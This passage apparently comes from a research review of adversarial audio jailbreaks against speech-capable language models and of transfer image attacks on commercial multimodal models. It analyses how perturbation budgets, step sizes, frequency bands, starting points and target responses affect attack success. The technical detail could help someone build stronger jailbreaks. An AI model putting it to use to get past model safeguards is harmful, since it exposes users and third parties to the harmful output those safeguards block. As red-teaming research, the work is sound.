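In the attacks without a limit, the transcripts changed early. The Music recording starts with two sung words, but Whisper transcribed it as an angry first-person statement by round 10 and as a string of insults by round 100. In the Mountain recording, one word of the boy's question had changed by round 10, and the question had become a statement about hate by round 250. When the researchers limited the attack, the transcripts stayed correct throughout, and the jailbreaks still succeeded on 7 to 40 per cent of prompts.

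If the limits had not constrained the search, it would have run the same way with or without them, apart from the random choice of target sentences. The transcripts differed, which suggests that the limits did constrain it. But Gupta and colleagues report unchanged transcripts for their limited attacks in general, not for each value of ε. A limit of 0.001 almost certainly constrained the search, but one of 0.1 may not have.

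Most of Peri and colleagues' attacks would have stayed within a budget anyway, so imposing one would have made no difference. This explanation fits the lower half of Gupta and colleagues' range poorly. For any sweep, researchers could show whether the limit constrained the attacks by reporting the share of samples that end at it, which would take almost no extra work.

### Success that has already levelled off

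A limit can constrain the perturbation without preventing any successes. The attacker uses the whole budget because the search keeps lowering its loss, even though a smaller perturbation would have worked. If this explanation is right, even the smallest tested budget is above the critical budget of every recording on which the attack can succeed, and the success rate should fall once ε is small enough.

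Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that shows a similar pattern with a different kind of limit. They took 20 prompts on which their attack on Qwen2-Audio had already worked and repeated the search, allowing the perturbation to use only certain frequencies:

| Frequencies available to the search | Share of the range | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 764–1,117 Hz | About 4% | 0% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | About 30% | 25% |
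| Both of these bands | About 34% | 40% |
| A random selection | About 54% | 86% on average |
| All | 100% | 95% |

The last row is high partly because of how the prompts were chosen. Even so, removing nearly half the available frequencies led to only about two fewer successes in 20, while removing two-thirds eliminated more than half of the successes. A sweep from 54 to 100 per cent of the frequencies would have shown almost no change. The arrangement of the frequencies may also matter, since the random selections were scattered and the bands were continuous.

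Chen and colleagues divided the spectrum into eight bands and deleted one band at a time from a finished perturbation, leaving the speech intact. The attack's success on 520 prompts fell from 77 per cent to between 5 and 29 per cent, depending on the band. Deleting the band from 764 to 1,117 Hz, which held only 7 per cent of the perturbation's energy, reduced success to 29 per cent. In a test on 50 prompts, restoring seven of the eight bands brought success back to only 28 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for all eight.

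A finished perturbation therefore seems to be a pattern whose parts work together, and a new search can often find another pattern that avoids the missing frequencies. Similarly, clipping a finished perturbation to a smaller ε would distort it and could ruin the attack, but in a budget sweep the attacker can search again under each limit.

Shrinking the whole perturbation by 4 to 13 per cent, which preserves its pattern, left success near its original level. Deleting a band changed the perturbation much more, so the comparison does not establish that the attack depends on the pattern and hardly at all on loudness. If a band holds a share e of the energy, deleting it changes the perturbation by √e of its L2 norm, while shrinking the whole perturbation to remove the same energy changes it by only 1 − √(1 − e). For these bands, the change from deletion was 3.8 to 7.3 times as large. Shrinking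 by 13 per cent is also a reduction of only 1.2 dB, so the test does not show whether the attacks would survive at a tenth of the level.

Levelling off fits Peri and colleagues' results well, since success was above 90 per cent with perturbations far smaller than most budgets in the literature. It fits Gupta and colleagues' sweep less well. Their average success under an ε limit was 17.7 per cent, but the same model gave toxic answers to 40 per cent of the prompts when they played it a one-second snippet optimised on all five recordings. Even heavily optimised audio failed on some prompts, so the ceiling may be below 100 per cent, but it cannot be as low as 17.7 per cent.

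WhisperInject already succeeded on 20 of its 23 test prompts at the smallest budget, so a larger budget could raise that count by at most three. It succeeded on only 61 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts at that budget, so a sweep on those prompts would be more informative. For the other attacks, researchers should test smaller budgets. They could start at ε = 0.00001, keep the audio in floating-point format so that rounding does not erase the perturbation, and find the smallest budget that works for each prompt.

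### A search that suits some budgets better than others

The best perturbation at ε = 0.3 is at least as good as the best one at ε = 0.2, but a search with the same settings may find a good one at 0.2 and miss it at 0.3. If this explains the dips, adjusting the step size and number of rounds at each budget should remove them.

In WhisperInject, changing ε automatically changes the step size. The attack does not clip. It adjusts an unlimited variable u for each sample and converts it into a perturbation with

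δ = ε · tanh(u)

where tanh is a smooth function that stays between -1 and 1. The conversion keeps every sample within the budget, but it also multiplies each step by ε. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* lists step sizes of 0.1 and 0.3 for u. With the optimiser it used, Adam, the first step changes u by about the full step size. At a step size of 0.1, the first round therefore moves almost every sample by 0.02 when ε = 0.2, by 0.03 when ε = 0.3 and by 0.05 when ε = 0.5. Unless the researchers reduced the step size to compensate, the searches at larger budgets were coarser.

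For speech at a level of 0.05, the first step at ε = 0.5 adds a perturbation with as much energy as the speech. A search that moves this far could jump over small perturbations that would have worked. Also, tanh flattens near its limits, so a sample that gets close to ε changes little with later changes in u. This does not prove that step size caused the dip at ε = 0.3, particularly since success recovered at 0.5, but it means that the sweep varied the step size as well as the budget.

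Gupta and colleagues found that an attack with no limit on the perturbation still usually failed when it started from silence. It never succeeded on more than 10 per cent of prompts in 1,000 rounds, compared with over 30 per cent when it started from random noise. With the silent start, the loss did not fall, and Whisper transcribed the audio as the single word "you" throughout. They suggest that a jailbreak may need some initial structure to build on.

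A simpler explanation is that exact silence may give the search no gradient to follow. Speech models usually begin by computing the power at each frequency, which is a squared quantity, and the slope of a square is zero at zero. Starting from noise as faint as one 16-bit step would distinguish between the two explanations. If the attack then worked, the problem was the missing gradient rather than a lack of structure in the sound.

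A similar shortcut could test whether the search causes the dips in the sweeps. Researchers could start the search at ε = 0.3 from the finished perturbations at ε = 0.2 and keep whichever version worked better. The 20 successful prompts should then remain successful, apart from variation in decoding or judging. If a fresh search at 0.3 still found only 15, the dip would be due to the search.

### Large perturbations that overshoot

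A tight limit could even help the attacker. Large perturbations may damage the input so badly that the model can no longer answer usefully. A search with more freedom may also fit its target sentences too closely and find a perturbation that works less well on other requests. The limit would then act as regularisation, a restriction that makes a solution fit its training data less well but new data better.

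In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the altered recordings did not appear to damage SALMONN's ability to answer questions. The researchers played them beside 20 typed reasoning questions that the model normally answers correctly. Its performance stayed close to 100 per cent and had little relation to how well the jailbreak worked. The harmful requests were also typed, so a distorted recording could not make them harder to understand.

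A perturbation is more likely to damage the request when the request is spoken, as in the attacks by Peri and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. If the model mishears the question, its answer may be harmless or irrelevant. If this happens, a larger share of failures should be garbled or off-topic answers instead of refusals as the budget grows. Gupta and colleagues could not have seen this pattern because their judge used only two labels.

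There is more support for overfitting. Gupta and colleagues tried up to 1,000 rounds and found that more rounds generally brought a modest improvement, but three of their five recordings did best with well under 1,000. In Mountain's transcript, the word "hate" appeared by round 250 and had turned into "hay" by round 1,000. If a tight limit kept the perturbation near where it would have been after fewer rounds, it could have had the same benefit as stopping early.

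In WhisperInject, the loss sometimes keeps falling while the model's answer gets no closer to the planned one, and the search then temporarily reverses direction. This is another sign that a lower loss does not guarantee a better attack, although the cause cannot be overfitting to a set of sentences, since each attack aims at a single response.

However, a low loss does not by itself make an attack less successful. The snippet optimised on all five recordings had the lowest loss and was among the more successful attacks, perhaps because the extra training data protected it from overfitting.

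Researchers could test for overfitting by holding out some target sentences and measuring the loss on them at each budget. If larger budgets lowered the loss on the training sentences but raised it on the held-out ones, a tight limit would be acting as regularisation. Training on more target sentences should then make success rise with the budget again. The overfitting explanation does not apply to attacks like Peri and colleagues', which check each answer to the actual request during the search and stop at the first success.

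### The recording and the target response

Attack success can vary more between recordings than between budgets, but that alone would not make average success the same at every budget. If the same recordings are used throughout, an easy recording raises the average at every budget and a hard one lowers it. The average shows no trend only if the budget has little effect, or if a tighter budget raises success on some recordings and lowers it on others.

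Gupta and colleagues' results for Mountain and Music show such opposite effects. With no stated limit, Mountain succeeded on 14 fewer prompts than at ε = 0.001, while Music succeeded on eight more. Averaging the two results hides most of these changes.

The starting loss may explain part of the difference, since limits generally did less harm to attacks on recordings with a lower initial loss. In the linear model, a recording that starts closer to the goal needs a smaller shift, so the attack can succeed at a smaller ε. This would explain why a tight limit hurts Mountain less than Music, but not why Mountain did better with the limit than without it. For that to happen, either the search must have missed better perturbations or the limit must have prevented overfitting.

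The choice of recording made less difference in WhisperInject. Across the three harmless phrases, success varied by three prompts out of 23 on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and by one on the 7B version. But all three phrases were short synthetic speech, so they differed much less from each other than a boy's question and a song do.

The response that the attacker tries to produce could matter more. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* compares three kinds of target response at ε = 0.2, with the same recording and prompts:

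| Target response | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer found by searching the attacked model | 20 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Harmful answer written by another model | 15 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| The attacked model's ordinary answer | 4 of 23 | 2 of 23 |

The last row exaggerates the importance of the target, because an attack aimed at an ordinary answer would often produce a harmless one even if it worked perfectly. Comparing the two harmful targets is fairer. On the Qwen model, switching between them changed the result from 20 to 15, the same change as raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3. On Phi-4 the difference was 12 prompts, too large to attribute to chance, but nobody has tested a range of budgets on that model.

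A response that came from the attacked model itself may already be fairly likely, so the perturbation would need to shift the model's output less. That would lower the critical budget, just as a low initial loss does. The paper did not control for the initial likelihood of the responses or for their length, so the advantage could have another cause.

An experiment could separate these influences by testing many recordings, several target responses and a wide range of budgets, running more than one search for each combination. If the recording or the target mattered most, its effect would be larger than that of ε across the whole range. Grouping the recordings by initial loss would also show whether the hard ones need larger budgets. If they do, the groups' success curves would have the same shape but be shifted along the ε axis.

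### Chance and selection

If the budget makes no difference and the variation is due to chance, a repeated sweep should have its peaks and dips in different places. The significance checks showed that the dip in the WhisperInject sweep is small enough to be due to chance.

Chance could also explain Gupta and colleagues' finding that the strictest limit gave the best attack. They tried four levels of each kind of limit, so the strictest level would come first a quarter of the time if strictness had no effect. It came first for the ε limits and the snippet lengths, but not for the frequency limits. The probability of the strictest level coming first by chance for at least two of the three kinds is 10/64, or about 16 per cent.

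Chance is a less convincing explanation for why success did not rise with ε. If all five recordings contributed 60 answers at each ε, each success rate is based on 300 answers. With average success near 18 per cent, random variation between answers would rarely create or hide a difference of more than about six points. The real margin is wider, because the same prompts recur and the result of each search also depends on chance. But these additional sources of variation would have to be very large to hide a 30-point rise over a thousandfold range of ε.

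Gupta and colleagues apparently chose the number of rounds for each recording before adding limits, which should have biased the comparison in favour of the attacks without a limit. Mountain still had higher success at ε = 0.001, so the choice of rounds is unlikely to have caused that result.

Researchers need one of the other explanations for a dip in attack success only if the dip stays at the same ε when they repeat the searches.

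### An image attack in which the budget mattered

The success of a recent attack on image models depended steeply on the perturbation budget. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) altered an image so that a commercial model would describe a different target image. They had no access to the commercial models' gradients, so they computed the perturbations on three public versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered and target images above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

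They tested 100 pairs of images on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The budget is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255:

| ε | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 28.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% |
| 32 | 80.0% |

An eightfold (18 dB) increase in the budget raised success twentyfold. The attack could easily reach the limit at every budget, since it could change a pixel by 1 in each of 300 rounds. Running the search for longer helped less. At ε = 16, success rose from 29.0 per cent after 50 rounds to 60.0 per cent after 300, but only to 62.3 per cent after 500.

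The linear model suggests why a limit should matter more without access to gradients. A perturbation computed on another model points only partly in the direction that works on the target. If it has a fraction c of the effect of a perturbation computed on the target itself, the critical budget is

T / (c · m · n)

where T is the shift required, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs, as before. With c = 0.01, the attacker needs a budget 100 times as large. A range of ε that lies entirely above the critical budgets of a white-box attack may then lie in the middle of those of a transfer attack.

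Another result from Yuan and colleagues fits this account. When they computed the perturbations on one CLIP model instead of three, average success at ε = 16 fell to about 14 per cent, half the rate with three models at ε = 8. Using a single model therefore reduced success more than halving the budget did, presumably because the perturbation then depended more on that model's peculiarities.

The search settings also affected success. At ε = 16, removing momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowered success from 60 to 38 per cent. Under the default settings, success still rose steadily with the budget, so an imperfect search does not necessarily hide a strong effect of the budget.

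The comparison with audio jailbreaks is suggestive at best, because the image study has no white-box version of the same attack. The goals also differ, since the image attack tries to make models describe the wrong picture, which they do not learn to refuse. A limit can still matter when the attacker has access to gradients. White-box attacks on Whisper did more damage as the budget grew, so the effect of a limit depends on where the tested range lies as well as on the attacker's access.

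There is some evidence from audio that transfer attacks need larger budgets. As the limit rose, Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbations stopped improving on the recogniser they were computed for but kept improving on a second one. Peri and colleagues' jailbreaks succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time on the models they were computed for, but at most 19.5 per cent when transferred between the team's own models. The team did not test whether louder perturbations would have transferred better.

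Researchers could use those models for a direct test by computing jailbreaks on one of them at budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 and playing the results to that model and the others. If gradient access explains the contrast with images, success on the attacked model should level off at a much smaller ε than on the others.
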